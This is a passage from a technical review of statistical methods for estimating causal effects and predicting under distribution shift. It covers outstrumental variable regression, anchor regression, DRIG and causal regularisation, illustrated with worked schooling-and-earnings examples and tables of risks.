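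They then estimated the effects of all the other agents on each agent in turn. Five conditions give four instruments, too few for 2SLS with ten predictors, but the other estimators can still use them. Long and colleagues counted an effect as strong if its whole confidence interval lay outside the range from −0.2 to 0.2. The hybrid estimator found 24 strong effects, compared with 13 in the earlier analysis. These included the complete chain from RAF through MEK to ERK, which researchers had treated as an important validation of an older network model of these data. The earlier analysis had missed the link from MEK to ERK. The hybrid estimator also found effects in both directions between several pairs, including RAF and MEK. These may reflect real feedback, or the reagents may do more than add to their targets. Recovering a known chain is encouraging, but it is only weak evidence that the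 other strong effects are real.

### Changes in how the confounder affects Y

Schur and colleagues use changes in the outcome equation to identify the causal effect, whereas all the methods so far treat such changes as a nuisance or a violation. Their outstrumental variable regression (OVR) can work even when X has the same distribution in every environment. The environments may differ in how the hidden confounder H affects Y, in a constant added to Y, and in the distributions of X and H. The causal coefficient has to stay fixed, and every value of X has to occur in every environment.

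Let Y ← Xβ + λₑH + noise, where λₑ is the effect of talent on earnings in environment e, and suppose that talent has the same relation to schooling everywhere. The method has three steps:

1. *Regression.* In each environment, estimate the mean of Y at every value of X. It equals xβ + λₑE[H | X = x].
2. *Contrast.* Subtract the result for one environment from the result for another. The causal part xβ cancels, and what is left is C(x) = (λ₂ − λ₁)E[H | X = x].
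3. *Adjustment.* Regress Y on X while adjusting for the environment and for C(X).

The contrast shows which values of X go with high or low talent, even though nobody measured talent. The third step then compares people with different schooling but the same contrast, and therefore the same average talent.

In this invented example, β is 1, and the effect of talent on earnings is 2 in the first environment and 3 in the second. Schooling takes three equally common values: basic (0), secondary (1) and university (2). Average talent is the same at the basic and secondary levels and higher among people who went to university.

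| Schooling | Average talent (hidden) | Mean earnings, environment 1 | Mean earnings, environment 2 | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 2 |

OLS gives 4 in the first environment and 5.5 in the second. The contrast is −1 for both basic and secondary schooling, so OVR compares these two levels. In both environments, earnings differ between them by 1, the causal coefficient. University education has a contrast that no other level shares, so people with it do not contribute to the estimate.

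This approach identifies the effect under two conditions. The *inclusion restriction* requires the contrast to determine the whole confounding bias in the reference environment. *Positivity* requires X to still vary after adjustment for the contrast and the environment. If there are several predictors, X must vary in every direction.

### When the contrast reveals X

Positivity fails in the most familiar case, with one predictor and a linear relation between H and X. If X ← H + noise, with both terms normal and of variance 1, then E[H | X] = X/2. With effects of talent of 2 and 3, the regressions in the two environments are

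- environment 1: X + 2(X/2) = 2X
- environment 2: X + 3(X/2) = 2.5X

The contrast is 0.5X, so people with the same contrast have the same schooling. Adjusting for the contrast therefore leaves no variation in X, and the estimate is 0/0.

No other method can recover the causal coefficient from the slopes of 2 and 2.5 alone, because they fit a coefficient of 1 with biases of 1 and 1.5 as well as a coefficient of 0 with biases of 2 and 2.5. Adding predictors does not solve the problem if E[H | X] remains linear. With schooling and work experience, for example, the contrast would identify one weighted sum of the two, but not the effect of changing that sum. OVR therefore depends on a nonlinear relation, like the one in the table, in which different values of X have the same average confounding. When the noise is not normal, features of the data beyond means and covariances can help instead. Schur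 and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Kivva and colleagues that identifies the effect of a single predictor in this way.

After estimating the contrast, an analyst can check positivity by seeing how much variation in X remains. The inclusion restriction concerns the hidden confounding and cannot be checked. It fails if some of the confounding is the same in all environments, because that part cancels from the contrast along with the causal effect. Suppose that, in both environments, diligence also adds 0.5 to the average earnings of people with secondary schooling but nothing to those of people with basic schooling. The contrast at these two levels of schooling does not change, but the estimated effect rises from 1 to 1.5.

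Schur and colleagues bound this kind of error. With one predictor,

|OVR coefficient − β| ≤ δ / (standard deviation of X after adjustment),

where δ² is the average variance of the confounding bias among people with the same contrast. In the example with diligence, δ is about 0.204 and the remaining standard deviation of X is about 0.408. The bound is therefore 0.5, which is exactly the error. A small violation does little harm if much of the variation in X remains, but it can do a great deal when positivity nearly fails.

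The inclusion restriction always holds if one environment is free of confounding, even if nobody knows which one. The contrast with that environment is then the confounding bias, apart from a constant. Positivity still has to hold. If two environments have slopes of 2 and 1 and one is a randomised experiment, OVR cannot determine which slope is causal. An analyst who knew which environment was the experiment could run OLS on it.

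### Estimating and testing OVR

Small errors in estimating the contrast can be serious. For example, if the true contrast is zero everywhere and the estimate is a tiny multiple of X, adjusting for the estimate removes all the variation in X. Schur and colleagues therefore estimate the contrast on separate data and measure the estimate's uncertainty by comparing two independent fits. They then add random noise of about that size before the third step. They prove that the resulting estimator converges to β if the two main conditions and some technical ones hold.

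OVR was compared with OLS, OLS with environment dummies, a partly linear neural network and anchor regression, which is a compromise between OLS and 2SLS. In six simulated settings, OVR had the lowest average error whenever the sample was larger than 2,000. Three settings did not enforce the inclusion restriction, and in two of those the environments also shifted X. This suggests that approximate validity is often enough, although the confounding in all six settings was nonlinear. The comparison did not include the Causal Dantzig or 2SLS.

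A test on real data used viewings from Kuaishou, a short-video platform. In one environment the platform's recommender system chose the videos, and in the other they were chosen at random. The predictors were six attributes of the video, such as its length and age, and the outcome was the logarithm of watch time. Each training set contained 80,079 viewings from each environment. The benchmark was an ordinary regression on 89,898 other viewings of randomly chosen videos.

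| Method | Average distance from the benchmark coefficients |
|---|---|
| OVR | 0.019 |
| Neural network | 0.095 |
| OLS with environment dummies | 0.104 |
| OLS | 0.129 |
| Anchor regression | 0.171 |

The result is impressive because none of the methods was given information about which environment was random. But this is also a favourable case, because one environment lacks the bias that OVR has to remove. Schur and colleagues also acknowledge that the benchmark is not a set of causal effects. Showing random videos does not randomise their attributes, so longer videos may still differ from shorter ones in quality or subject.

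### One system under five changes

The next table compares four of these methods on the same system. The first environment has X ← H + noise and Y ← X + 2H + noise, with normal variables of variance 1, and the second differs in one respect. In the first row only, the means of X are −1 and +1. "Equal distributions" refers to the weaker test that Peters and colleagues propose for hidden confounding. "Open" means the data do not determine the coefficient. The true coefficient is always 1, and the data are unlimited.

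| What changes in the second environment | 2SLS | Causal Dantzig | Equal distributions | OVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of X | 1 | Open | 1 | 2 |
| Variance of the noise in X, from 1 to 4 | Open | 1 | 1 | Open |
| X assigned at random, with variance 4 | Open | 0 | 1 or −1 | Open |
| Effect of H on X, from 1 to 2 | Open | 5/3 | 1 or 7/3 | Open |
| Effect of H on Y, from 2 to 3 | Open | No solution | 3.5 | Open |

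An open coefficient is the less dangerous failure, because in a real sample it usually produces a very wide confidence interval. The wrong answers of 0, 5/3, 2 and 3.5 would come with narrow intervals that give no sign of the error. In the first row, the contrast is the same for everyone, so OVR only adjusts for the environment, keeps all the confounding within each environment, and gives 2.

If the mean of X also differed between the environments, 2SLS would return 1 in every row, because talent averages zero in both. An analyst with a valid shift in the mean therefore needs to know less about what else changed than one who relies on variances or on the outcome equation. Without such a shift, choosing a method requires knowing how the environments changed X and Y, which the analyst often cannot learn from two environments and a single predictor.

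## Prediction under weak and strong shifts when the instruments are valid

A valid instrument can identify the causal coefficient exactly, but another coefficient may predict better. The best coefficient for prediction depends on how far X shifts in the new environment and whether the hidden confounder still affects X there.

### Why the causal coefficient can predict worse

Take again the running example with a constant t in place of A in the new environment. The residual for a candidate b is

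Y − Xb = (1 − b)t + (3 − b)H + (1 − b)(noise in X) + noise in Y.

H and the two noise terms are independent with variance 1, so the expected squared error, or risk, is

R(b, t) = (1 − b)²t² + (3 − b)² + (1 − b)² + 1.

Without a shift, the best b is 2, with a risk of 3, while the causal coefficient has a risk of 5. People with more schooling tend to be more talented, so with a coefficient above 1, schooling also serves as a proxy for unmeasured talent.

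This no longer works under a shift, because the shift raises everyone's schooling without making anyone more talented. Predicting with a coefficient of 2 assumes that the extra schooling reflects extra talent, so the predictions are too high by t on average. The error grows with the shift, so the causal coefficient has the lowest worst-case risk when shifts are unlimited, as in Bühlmann's setting.

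For a shift of known size, the best b is 1 + 2/(t² + 2), which is always above 1. Its advantage over the causal coefficient is 4/(t² + 2), which falls from 2 at t = 0 to about 0.15 at t = 5. If talent had no effect on earnings, OLS would also give 1 and there would be no trade-off.

### Anchor regression

Rothenhäusler and colleagues proposed anchor regression as a way to choose a coefficient between these extremes. The anchor variable is an observed outside variable, often an environment label. It need not be a valid instrument, but here it is. The method splits the residual into a part that A explains linearly and a part that it does not, and minimises

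E[(part unexplained by A)²] + γ E[(part explained by A)²].

If A is a set of environment dummies, the explained part is the mean residual in each environment and the unexplained part is the deviation from that mean. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) therefore describes the method as penalising differences between the environments' mean residuals.

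Three values of γ give familiar estimators:

- γ = 0 ignores the mean residuals. This is the regression that first subtracts each environment's means from X and Y.
- γ = 1 gives both parts equal weight, so they add up to the whole squared residual and the method is OLS.
- As γ goes to infinity, the mean residuals have to become equal, and the coefficient approaches that of 2SLS.

In the running example, A explains (1 − b)A, whose average square is (1 − b)². The objective is therefore

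(3 − b)² + (1 − b)² + 1 + γ(1 − b)²,

and setting its derivative to zero gives

b = (γ + 4) / (γ + 2).

This coefficient is a weighted average of the within-group coefficient, 2, and the between-group coefficient, 1, with weights 2 and γ. It is 2 at γ = 0, 5/3 at γ = 1 (the OLS coefficient) and 9/7 at γ = 5, and it approaches 1 as γ grows.

Anchor regression needs only ordinary regression software. The analyst multiplies the environment means of X and Y by √γ, leaves the deviations from those means unchanged, and runs OLS on the result. With γ = 5, this moves the two groups from −1 and +1 to about −2.24 and +2.24, as if the outside circumstance had been that much stronger. The usual p-values and confidence intervals from this regression are not valid. Anchor regression has the same algebraic form as the k-class estimators, which econometricians developed to estimate causal coefficients.

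### The worst-case theorem

Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that the anchor objective equals a worst-case risk. With one predictor, it is the largest risk over all shifts in X whose square is at most γ times the average squared shift in the training data. In the running example that average is E[A²] = 1, so the theorem covers every t between −√γ and √γ.

With several predictors, let dₑ be the row of amounts by which environment e shifts their means in the training data, and let πₑ be that environment's share of the records. A new shift d is allowed if, for every column of weights c,

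(dc)² ≤ γ Σₑ πₑ(dₑc)².

In other words, no weighted sum of the predictors may shift by more than √γ times its root-mean-square shift in training.

The proof is short when the instruments are valid, the equations are linear and the environments only shift the means of centred variables:

1. The residual is X(β − b) + U. A shift d changes its mean by d(β − b) and changes nothing else. The risk is therefore V(b) + (d(β − b))², where V(b) is the variance of the residual within an environment.
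2. In the training data, the mean residual in environment e is dₑ(β − b), so the anchor objective is V(b) + γ Σₑ πₑ(dₑ(β − b))².
3. Put c = β − b in the definition of an allowed shift. The risk under any allowed shift is then at most the anchor objective.
4. The shift d = √γ Σₑ πₑ(dₑc)dₑ / √(Σₑ πₑ(dₑc)²) reaches this bound, and it is allowed by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. (If the denominator is zero, no allowed shift changes the mean residual and the bound holds trivially.)

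Minimising the anchor objective therefore minimises the worst-case risk. OLS is the case γ = 1, so it offers the best protection against shifts no larger than those in training. Larger shifts require anchor regression with γ > 1. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove a more general form of the theorem that also allows the anchor to affect Y or H.

The result also holds for random shifts that are independent of H and the noise, if we limit their average square instead of their size. For example, adding noise with variance 9 to schooling raises the risk of each coefficient by the same amount as shifting everyone's schooling by 3.

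Other robust methods define the test distributions by their distance from the training distribution. Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023) object in *Causality-oriented robustness* that protecting against a distant shift in one direction then requires a very large radius, which includes equally distant changes of every other kind and makes the predictions too cautious. Group distributionally robust optimisation instead minimises the largest risk among the training environments. In the running example, the two groups have the same risk for every b, so this method returns the OLS coefficient and gives no protection beyond the shifts already seen.

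γ can also be interpreted as a probability if future environments are random draws. Suppose that A is normally distributed with variance 1 instead of taking the values −1 and +1. The risk in an environment then rises with A², which is below 3.84 in 95% of environments. Anchor regression with γ = 3.84 therefore minimises the level of risk that only 5% of environments exceed. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove this for jointly normal data.

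This criterion ignores how bad the remaining 5% of cases are. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over those worst cases. A² averages about 5.6 in them, so γ = 5.6 minimises CVaR here. *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* (2026) applies this measure to anchor regression.

### The running example in numbers

The table gives the risk R(b, t) for four coefficients.

| Shift t | b = 2 (γ = 0) | b = 5/3 (OLS) | b = 9/7 (γ = 5) | b = 1 (causal) |
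|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.22 | 4.02 | 5.00 |
| 1.8 | 6.24 | 4.66 | 4.28 | 5.00 |
| 3 | 12.00 | 7.22 | 4.76 | 5.00 |
| 5 | 28.00 | 14.33 | 6.06 | 5.00 |

Rothenhäusler and colleagues show that, at the shift of 1.8, anchor regression with γ = 1.8² = 3.24 has lower risk than all three standard estimators. Its risk is 4.24, the lowest possible at that shift.

OLS predicts better than the causal coefficient when |t| is below 2, and anchor regression with γ = 5 does when |t| is below about 3.46. For a general γ, the limit on |t| is √(2γ + 2), which is always more than 1.4 times the largest shift the method was set to guard against. So in this example, anchor regression still predicts better than the causal coefficient when the shift is moderately underestimated.

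These comparisons assume that the analyst fixes b in advance and knows nothing about the new environment. If the analyst has schooling records from the new environment, even without earnings, their average gives t. The analyst can then predict earnings as t + 2(X − t), which has a risk of 3 for every t. This rule applies the causal coefficient to the shift that everyone shares and the within-group coefficient to the differences between people. It assumes that the new environment changes only the mean of X.

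### Directions in which the training data never shifted

The theorem covers only shifts in directions that the training environments produced. With several predictors, this limit matters even when γ is very large. In the earlier example, the two groups differ by 2 in the mean of X₁ and by 1 in the mean of X₂, and the causal coefficients are 1 and 3. We also assume now that X₂ is A/2 plus independent noise with variance 1.

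Every pair of coefficients (b₁, b₂) with 2b₁ + b₂ = 5 equalises the mean residuals. As γ goes to infinity, anchor regression converges to the one with the lowest risk on the training data, (4/3, 7/3). This pair has a risk of 4.33 under any shift, however large, that moves X₁ twice as far as X₂, while the causal pair (1, 3) has a risk of 5. So if the shifts are all in one direction, making them large does not make the causal coefficients optimal.

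The advantage can disappear when the shift changes direction. If a new environment shifts X₂ alone by s, the risk of the pair (4/3, 7/3) is 4.33 + (4/9)s², which exceeds 5 once |s| is above about 1.22.

More varied environments would extend the protection, but Rothenhäusler and colleagues warn that adding anchors for shifts that will not happen again makes the predictions unnecessarily cautious. They usually advise giving every environment the same weight when sizes are very unequal, because an environment with few records otherwise contributes little to the average squared shift.

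### Setting X independently of the confounder

Shifts leave the influence of talent on schooling intact, but a lottery that assigned years of schooling at random would remove it. Researchers often call such an assignment a hard intervention.

In *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2021) call an intervention *confounding-removing* if it makes X independent of H, and *confounding-preserving* if H enters X through the same term as before, as it does under a shift.

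If schooling is assigned at random, the risk of a coefficient b in the running example is

5 + (1 − b)²E[X²].

No coefficient can now have lower risk than the causal one, even if X hardly varies. Suppose the lottery gives schooling the same distribution it had in the training data, where E[X²] = 3. The risk of the OLS coefficient still rises from 3.67 to 6.33, and comparing the distribution of X in the old and new data would not reveal this increase.

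Christiansen and colleagues use this to show when the causal function is optimal. They write the outcome as Y ← f(X) + U, where f may be nonlinear, and consider interventions that do not change f or the distribution of U. They prove in Proposition 3.1 that the causal function minimises the worst-case risk if the set of possible test environments includes at least one confounding-removing intervention, whatever other interventions it contains.

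The causal function has the same risk, the variance of U, in every environment. When X is independent of H, no other function has a lower risk, so the worst-case risk of every other function is at least as high.

Other coefficients may have the same worst-case risk as the causal one. Suppose the set of interventions contains only shifts of size 1 or less and one intervention that removes confounding by setting X to 0 for everyone. Every b has a risk of 5 under that intervention. OLS then has the same worst-case risk as the causal coefficient and a lower risk under each of the shifts.

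Proposition 3.2 concerns linear functions and does not require the confounding to disappear. It applies when the interventions can make X vary without limit in every direction at once, as random shifts of unlimited variance do, and the causal function is then the only solution. The same holds for unlimited fixed shifts, because whenever b differs from β, some shift makes the mean residual arbitrarily large. The previous example does not meet the proposition's condition because its shifts lie along a single line.

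Interventions can also change the strength of the confounding. Suppose X ← kH + noise, where k = 1 in training but may differ in the new environment. The OLS coefficient has a risk of 1.44 if k rises to 3, but 8.56 if k falls to −1, so that talented people get less schooling. The causal coefficient has a risk of 5 in both cases. Christiansen and colleagues study a related system in which the scale of H cannot be determined from the training data and the new environment sets X to a multiple of H. They prove that every coefficient except the causal one may perform arbitrarily badly. In that system too, the causal coefficient is not always optimal, but its risk is known.

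### When the set of interventions is misjudged

How well a coefficient optimized for a limited set of shifts performs depends on whether that set is specified correctly. By Proposition 3.4, if the true set of interventions lies inside the assumed one, the function that minimizes worst-case risk over the assumed set has a worst-case risk no higher than the causal function's. If the true set extends further, this function can do worse than the causal function, even when all functions are linear.

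Underestimating future shifts can increase the risk far more than overestimating them. Someone who chooses γ = 5 in the running example and meets a shift of 10 has a risk of about 12.2 instead of 5, and this excess grows without limit as the shift grows. Someone who prepares for shifts of up to 5, with γ = 25, and meets none larger than 1 has a risk of at most 4.72, compared with at most 3.67 for OLS. Being too cautious never adds more than 2 to the risk here, because no coefficient has a risk below 3 and the too-cautious coefficients have risks of at most 5. An analyst with little idea of the future shifts therefore has good reason to stay close to the causal coefficient.

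Proposition 3.3 limits how far an alternative can depart from the causal function while matching or improving on its worst-case risk. The expected squared difference between their predictions can be at most four times the variance of U in every environment of the set. In the running example, with shifts of up to T, this means

(b − 1)²(T² + 2) ≤ 20.

If T = 100, b must be within about 0.045 of the causal coefficient. This bound is loose, since the optimal coefficient for that set is only 0.0002 above 1, but it tightens as the shifts grow. Christiansen and colleagues use it to prove Proposition 3.2.

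### Learning from shifts in variance

Anchor regression can protect against extra variance in X, but it learns from the training data only through the environments' means. In the earlier Causal Dantzig example, where the groups differ only in the variance of the noise in X (1 and 4), the penalty has no effect, so anchor regression gives the pooled OLS coefficient, 11/7, for any γ above zero.

Shen and colleagues developed distributional robustness via invariant gradients (DRIG) to use such changes. The method compares the risks of whole environments instead of their mean residuals. It minimises

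R₀(b) + γ Σₑ ωₑ(Rₑ(b) − R₀(b)),

where Rₑ is the risk in environment e, R₀ is the risk in the environment where it is lowest, and the weights ωₑ add up to one. Setting γ = 0 gives OLS on that reference environment, and γ = 1 gives OLS on the pooled data. With two environments, the limit as γ goes to infinity is the Causal Dantzig.

In the example, R₁(b) − R₀(b) = 3(1 − b)². With equal weights, the solution is

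b = (4 + 1.5γ) / (2 + 1.5γ).

This is 2 at γ = 0, about 1.21 at γ = 5 and 1 in the limit. The protection covers any random shift in X whose mean square is at most 1.5γ.

DRIG's guarantee requires the reference environment to be the least disturbed one. Let Sₑ be the matrix of average squares and products of the noise terms in environment e, including any intervention, with e = 0 for the reference. The difference Sₑ − S₀ must be positive semidefinite for every e, meaning that no weighted sum of the noise terms has a smaller average square in environment e than in the reference. Under this condition, DRIG minimises the worst-case risk over all test environments whose matrix is at most S₀ + γ Σₑ ωₑ(Sₑ − S₀) in the same sense.

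If environments differ only in their means and the reference environment has a shift of zero, DRIG and anchor regression have the same objective. The original running example has no such environment. Its groups shift X by −1 and +1, so their risks are equal for every b and DRIG returns the OLS coefficient. Subtracting the first group's means from X and Y in both groups changes the shifts to 0 and 2, so the first group can serve as the reference.

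In an example from Shen and colleagues, the causal coefficient is 2 and the second environment adds a random amount to X with mean 0.5 and variance 1. With γ = 5, the coefficients are about 2.12 for DRIG, 2.24 for anchor regression and 2.31 for pooled OLS. The next table gives their risks in test environments that add a random amount to X, by the mean square of that amount.

| Average squared shift | DRIG | Anchor regression | Pooled OLS | Causal |
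|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 1.10 | 1.26 | 1.00 |

DRIG does better under the larger shift because it is more conservative at the same γ. With one predictor, anchor regression could reach the same coefficient with a larger γ. With many predictors, DRIG has a more fundamental advantage. The means of two environments differ along only one direction, but their variances can differ in all directions, and DRIG can protect against shifts in all of them.

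Its limiting coefficient is causal if the environments disturb every predictor sufficiently and do not act on Y or on the hidden confounders U. Requiring a least disturbed environment gives some protection against mistakes here. If the environments do not act on U, this requirement can hold only if the covariance between U and the noise in X is also the same in every environment, which is necessary for the limit to be causal.

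The requirement can be checked with the observed variables. In the earlier example where the second environment assigned schooling at random with variance 4, E[X²] rises from 2 to 4 but E[Y²] falls from 11 to 9. Neither environment is less disturbed than the other, so the requirement fails, which is a reason not to use DRIG in this example, where the Causal Dantzig gives a coefficient of 0.

### Causal regularisation with two environments

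In *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026) drop the requirement of a least disturbed environment. They also do not assume that the data come from a linear system, or even from a causal one. Their method needs only the average squares and products of X and Y in two environments.

Let G be the difference between the environments in E[X²] and Z the difference in E[XY]. With several predictors, G is a matrix and Z a vector. The generalised Causal Dantzig is any coefficient b* that solves Gb* = Z. Causal regularisation minimises

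average risk in the two environments + (γ/2)(b − b*)ᵀG⁺(b − b*),

where G⁺ is G with its negative eigenvalues made positive. This change ensures that the second term is a penalty in every direction, even if some predictors vary more in the first environment and others in the second. At γ = 0 the method is OLS with equal weight on the environments, and as γ grows it approaches b*. In the example where the variance of the noise in X was 1 and 4, it gives the same coefficients as DRIG with γ higher by one.

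Berarducci and colleagues prove that this objective equals the worst-case risk over a set of environments. The set contains every distribution whose second moments (the expected squares and products of the variables) are at most the training average plus a multiple, set by γ, of the difference between the environments. The guarantee needs few assumptions because the data define the set, but future environments may fall outside it.

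The case of randomly assigned schooling shows why that question matters. There G = 2 and Z = 0, so b* = 0. The set consists of environments where recorded schooling varies more but is no more closely related to earnings, as if schooling were recorded with larger random errors. A coefficient near 0 is sensible for such errors, and Rothenhäusler and colleagues note that protecting against them leads to ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients towards zero. But under a shift t in actual schooling, a coefficient of 0 has a risk of t² + 11, compared with 5 for the causal coefficient. DRIG's requirement would rule out this case.

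In the original running example, G and Z are both zero, as they were for the Causal Dantzig, so the coefficient stays at 5/3 for every γ. Measuring both variables relative to one group's means helps here too, because G and Z both become 4 and b* becomes 1.

The theorem on when the limit is causal has three conditions:

- The mean of Y given its direct causes is linear and the same in every environment, with the causal coefficients as its slopes.
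- E[X(Y − Xβ)] is the same in every environment.
- G is invertible, so that the environments differ in every direction.

The second and third conditions together are enough without the first, by the same subtraction that justifies the Causal Dantzig. The first condition rules out hidden confounding between Y and its direct causes. It therefore fails in the example with noise variances of 1 and 4, although the limit there is still the causal coefficient. The second condition cannot be tested with two environments, because b* satisfies it by construction whether or not b* is causal.

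Berarducci and colleagues illustrate a failure with two predictors, where X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂. The second environment shifts both predictors and Y itself. The causal coefficients are 1 for X₁ and 0 for X₂, but the estimated limits are about 0.44 and −0.92, because X₂ carries information about the shift in Y.

In another example, one environment shifts only X₁, the other shifts only X₂, and neither shift directly affects Y. Causal regularisation then approaches the causal coefficients, but anchor regression does not, because two environments give it only one equation for two coefficients.

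They also tested the method on measurements of gene activity in single human cells, predicting one gene from nine others. One training environment had 11,485 control cells, and the other had 1,120 cells in which researchers had intervened on one of four predictor genes. The test data came from 417 other interventions. With all the training data and γ = 1.93, OLS had the lower error in about 75% of the test environments, although the differences were generally small. With only 100 cells from each training environment and γ = 0.28, OLS had the lower error in 23%.

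Berarducci and colleagues attribute the first result to the many test environments that resembled the training data, where OLS is hard to beat. They roughly classify 121 of the 417 test environments as within the range that OLS already covers, and another 77 as within the range added by γ = 1.93. The other 219, more than half, are outside the set for which the method has a guarantee. The better result in small samples may come more from reduced sampling error than from protection against shifts, since the cells came from the same training environments and the chosen γ was smaller.

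## Prediction when environments also affect the outcome or the confounder

The causal coefficient has the same risk in every new environment only if the environments do not affect the outcome equation or the hidden confounder. This condition fails when, for example, some hospitals admit sicker patients or countries have different wage agreements. The invariant coefficient is then usually not causal, but it can predict better than the causal one in new environments that differ in the same way as the training environments did.

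### An example with two kinds of shift

Suppose that A marks two regions, and that better childhood nutrition in one of them raised talent. Talent then affects schooling and earnings:

- H ← A + noise
- X ← H + noise
- Y ← X + 2H + noise

A is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and each noise term has variance 1. The causal coefficient is 1, as before. But one more unit of talent raises schooling by 1 and earnings by 1 + 2 = 3, so the regional means are −1 and +1 for X and −3 and +3 for Y. The invariant coefficient is therefore 3.

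For a candidate b, the residual is

Y − Xb = (3 − b)H + (1 − b)(noise in X) + noise in Y.

In a new region where nutrition adds t to talent in place of A, the risk is

(3 − b)²(t² + 1) + (1 − b)² + 1.

With b = 3, talent drops out of the residual and the risk is 5 for every t. The causal coefficient has a risk of 4t² + 5, because it accounts for the extra schooling but not for the 2t that talent adds directly to earnings.

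Now suppose the new region has ordinary talent but a higher school-leaving age, which adds t only to schooling. The risks of the two coefficients then swap.

| Coefficient | Risk if H shifts by t | Risk if X alone shifts by t |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (causal) | 4t² + 5 | 5 |
| 2 (adjusting for A) | t² + 3 | t² + 3 |
| 7/3 (OLS) | 0.44t² + 3.22 | 1.78t² + 3.22 |
| 3 (invariant) | 5 | 4t² + 5 |

Rothenhäusler and colleagues also consider a shift in the hidden confounder. In their comparison, the causal coefficient predicts worse than OLS, adjustment for A and anchor regression with γ = 5, whatever the size of the shift.

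In the two-region example, anchor regression gives the coefficient (3γ + 4)/(γ + 2). As γ grows, this moves from 2 towards 3, away from the causal coefficient. The training data contain only shifts in talent, so the method gives no protection against a change in the school-leaving age. No coefficient b can protect against unlimited shifts of both kinds, because 3 − b and 1 − b cannot both be zero. If the next region might shift either variable by up to T, but not both, the best choice is b = 2, with a worst-case risk of T² + 3.

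### When the residuals keep the same distribution

The invariant coefficient protects against all further shifts in the directions that the training environments displayed. To state this as a theorem, suppose that the equations for X, Y and H are linear and that the environment adds MA to them. Each column of the matrix M records how much one column of A adds directly to each variable. In a new environment, a shift v replaces MA, while the noise and the equations stay as they were. Assume that A is centred and independent of the noise and that its columns are not redundant. Bühlmann then states that

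E[A(Y − Xb)] = 0

holds if and only if the residual Y − Xb has the same distribution under every shift v that is a combination of the columns of M.

The proof takes three steps:

1. Solving the linear equations makes every variable a weighted sum of the noise terms and the shifts. The residual is therefore w·(noise) + w·v, where the weights w depend on b.
2. In the training data v is MA, and A is independent of the noise. The residual is then uncorrelated with A only if w·m = 0 for every column m of M.
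3. In that case w·v = 0 for every combination of those columns, so only w·(noise) is left, and its distribution never changes. Conversely, if the distribution never changes, neither does its mean, so w·v must be zero for all these shifts.

In the two-region example, the weights are 3 − b on H, 1 − b on X and 1 on Y. The regions act directly only on H, so the condition is 3 − b = 0.

The theorem, like the worst-case guarantee for a finite γ, does not require A to be a valid instrument, so it can also protect against shifts that act on Y or H.

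For some sets of environments, no invariant coefficient exists. If the two regions differed only in a direct effect on earnings, the means of Y would differ but those of X would not. Anchor regression would return 2 for every γ, and a new direct effect of size t would add t² to the risk of every coefficient. An invariant coefficient exists only if the gaps in the mean of Y are a linear combination of the gaps in the means of the predictors, which Rothenhäusler and colleagues call the projectability condition. It holds automatically when the independent comparisons between environments do not outnumber the predictors and shift them in different directions. With more environments, the J test checks this condition.

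Rothenhäusler and colleagues also prove that the limiting coefficient is replicable, meaning that it stays the same in a second study whose environments shift the variables in the same directions but by different amounts. If nutrition differed five times as much between the regions in a second study, OLS would give 2.93 instead of 2.33, but the invariant coefficient would still be 3. The theorem allows the variances and covariances of the noise to change only by a common factor. This restriction matters when several coefficients are invariant, because the method then picks the one with the lowest risk, and the noise determines which one that is.

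### Diluted causality

Bühlmann calls a predictor "diluted causal" if its coefficient is not zero in the limit as γ goes to infinity. Such predictors help explain Y in a stable way across many large shifts. He considers them more meaningful than the important variables in an ordinary regression, even when the instruments are invalid.

A predictor can be diluted causal without having any effect on Y, so the name can mislead. If we remove schooling from the equation for earnings in the two-region example, so that Y ← 2H + noise, the invariant coefficient is 2. Schooling is still a reliable indicator of how nutrition has changed earnings, but a policy that lengthened schooling would not change earnings.

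A true cause can also fail to qualify as "diluted causal". Suppose that X ← A + H + noise and Y ← X + 2H + noise, as in the running example, but that H ← −A/3 + noise. The group with more schooling then has less talent on average, the effects of schooling and talent on mean earnings cancel, and the invariant coefficient is 0. "Diluted causal" therefore describes how a predictor behaves under one family of shifts, and a researcher who wants to change Y needs other evidence.

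Rothenhäusler and colleagues propose a stricter criterion, *anchor stability*, which requires anchor regression to give the same coefficients for every γ. This holds if the two ends of the range agree, namely the regression that adjusts for A and the limit for large γ. When such invariant coefficients exist, OLS on any data shifted in the observed directions also gives them, with the same risk each time.

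Under three further assumptions, anchor-stable coefficients are causal and there is no hidden confounding: the system has no feedback, some anchor acts directly on each predictor, and no two influences cancel by coincidence. Without the last assumption, the conclusion can fail. If H ← A + noise in the system just described, adjusting for A and 2SLS both give 2, although the causal coefficient is 1. The value 2 is ideal for prediction, with a risk of 3 under every shift in the same direction, but it is double the true effect of schooling.

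### Didelez's questions about anchors and interventions

Commenting on Bühlmann's article, Didelez asked what a coefficient from anchor regression is for, partly out of concern that adjusting for a valid instrument can amplify bias. In the two-region example, by contrast, adjusting for A moves the estimate from 7/3 to 2, closer to the causal coefficient, because A affects schooling only through talent and so acts as a confounder. 2SLS, which is exact when A is a valid instrument, does worse here than OLS or adjustment. Bühlmann agreed in his reply that the right γ depends on the nature of the anchors and how the variables are related.

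Didelez also asked which variables should count as anchors and which as covariates. For prediction, the answer depends largely on what the new data will contain. A hospital label has no known effect for a hospital outside the training data, so it can serve only as an anchor. A measured quantity, such as the quality of childhood nutrition, could be used as a predictor. In the two-region example, if nutrition in the new region were recorded as t, the best prediction would be 2X + t, with a risk of 3 for every t. Using nutrition only as an anchor raises the lowest constant risk to 5. But the prediction 2X + t depends on the effect of nutrition staying linear well outside the training range.

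The third issue is that the guarantee covers shifts but not interventions that set X from outside, which Bühlmann says have a strong "decoupling" effect. Suppose a lottery in the two regions assigned schooling at random with the same variance as before. Schooling would no longer indicate talent, and the risk of the invariant coefficient would rise from 5 to 21. The causal coefficient would have a risk of 9, as in the training data. According to Bühlmann, an analyst has to ask which type of intervention is a reasonable approximation in the application.

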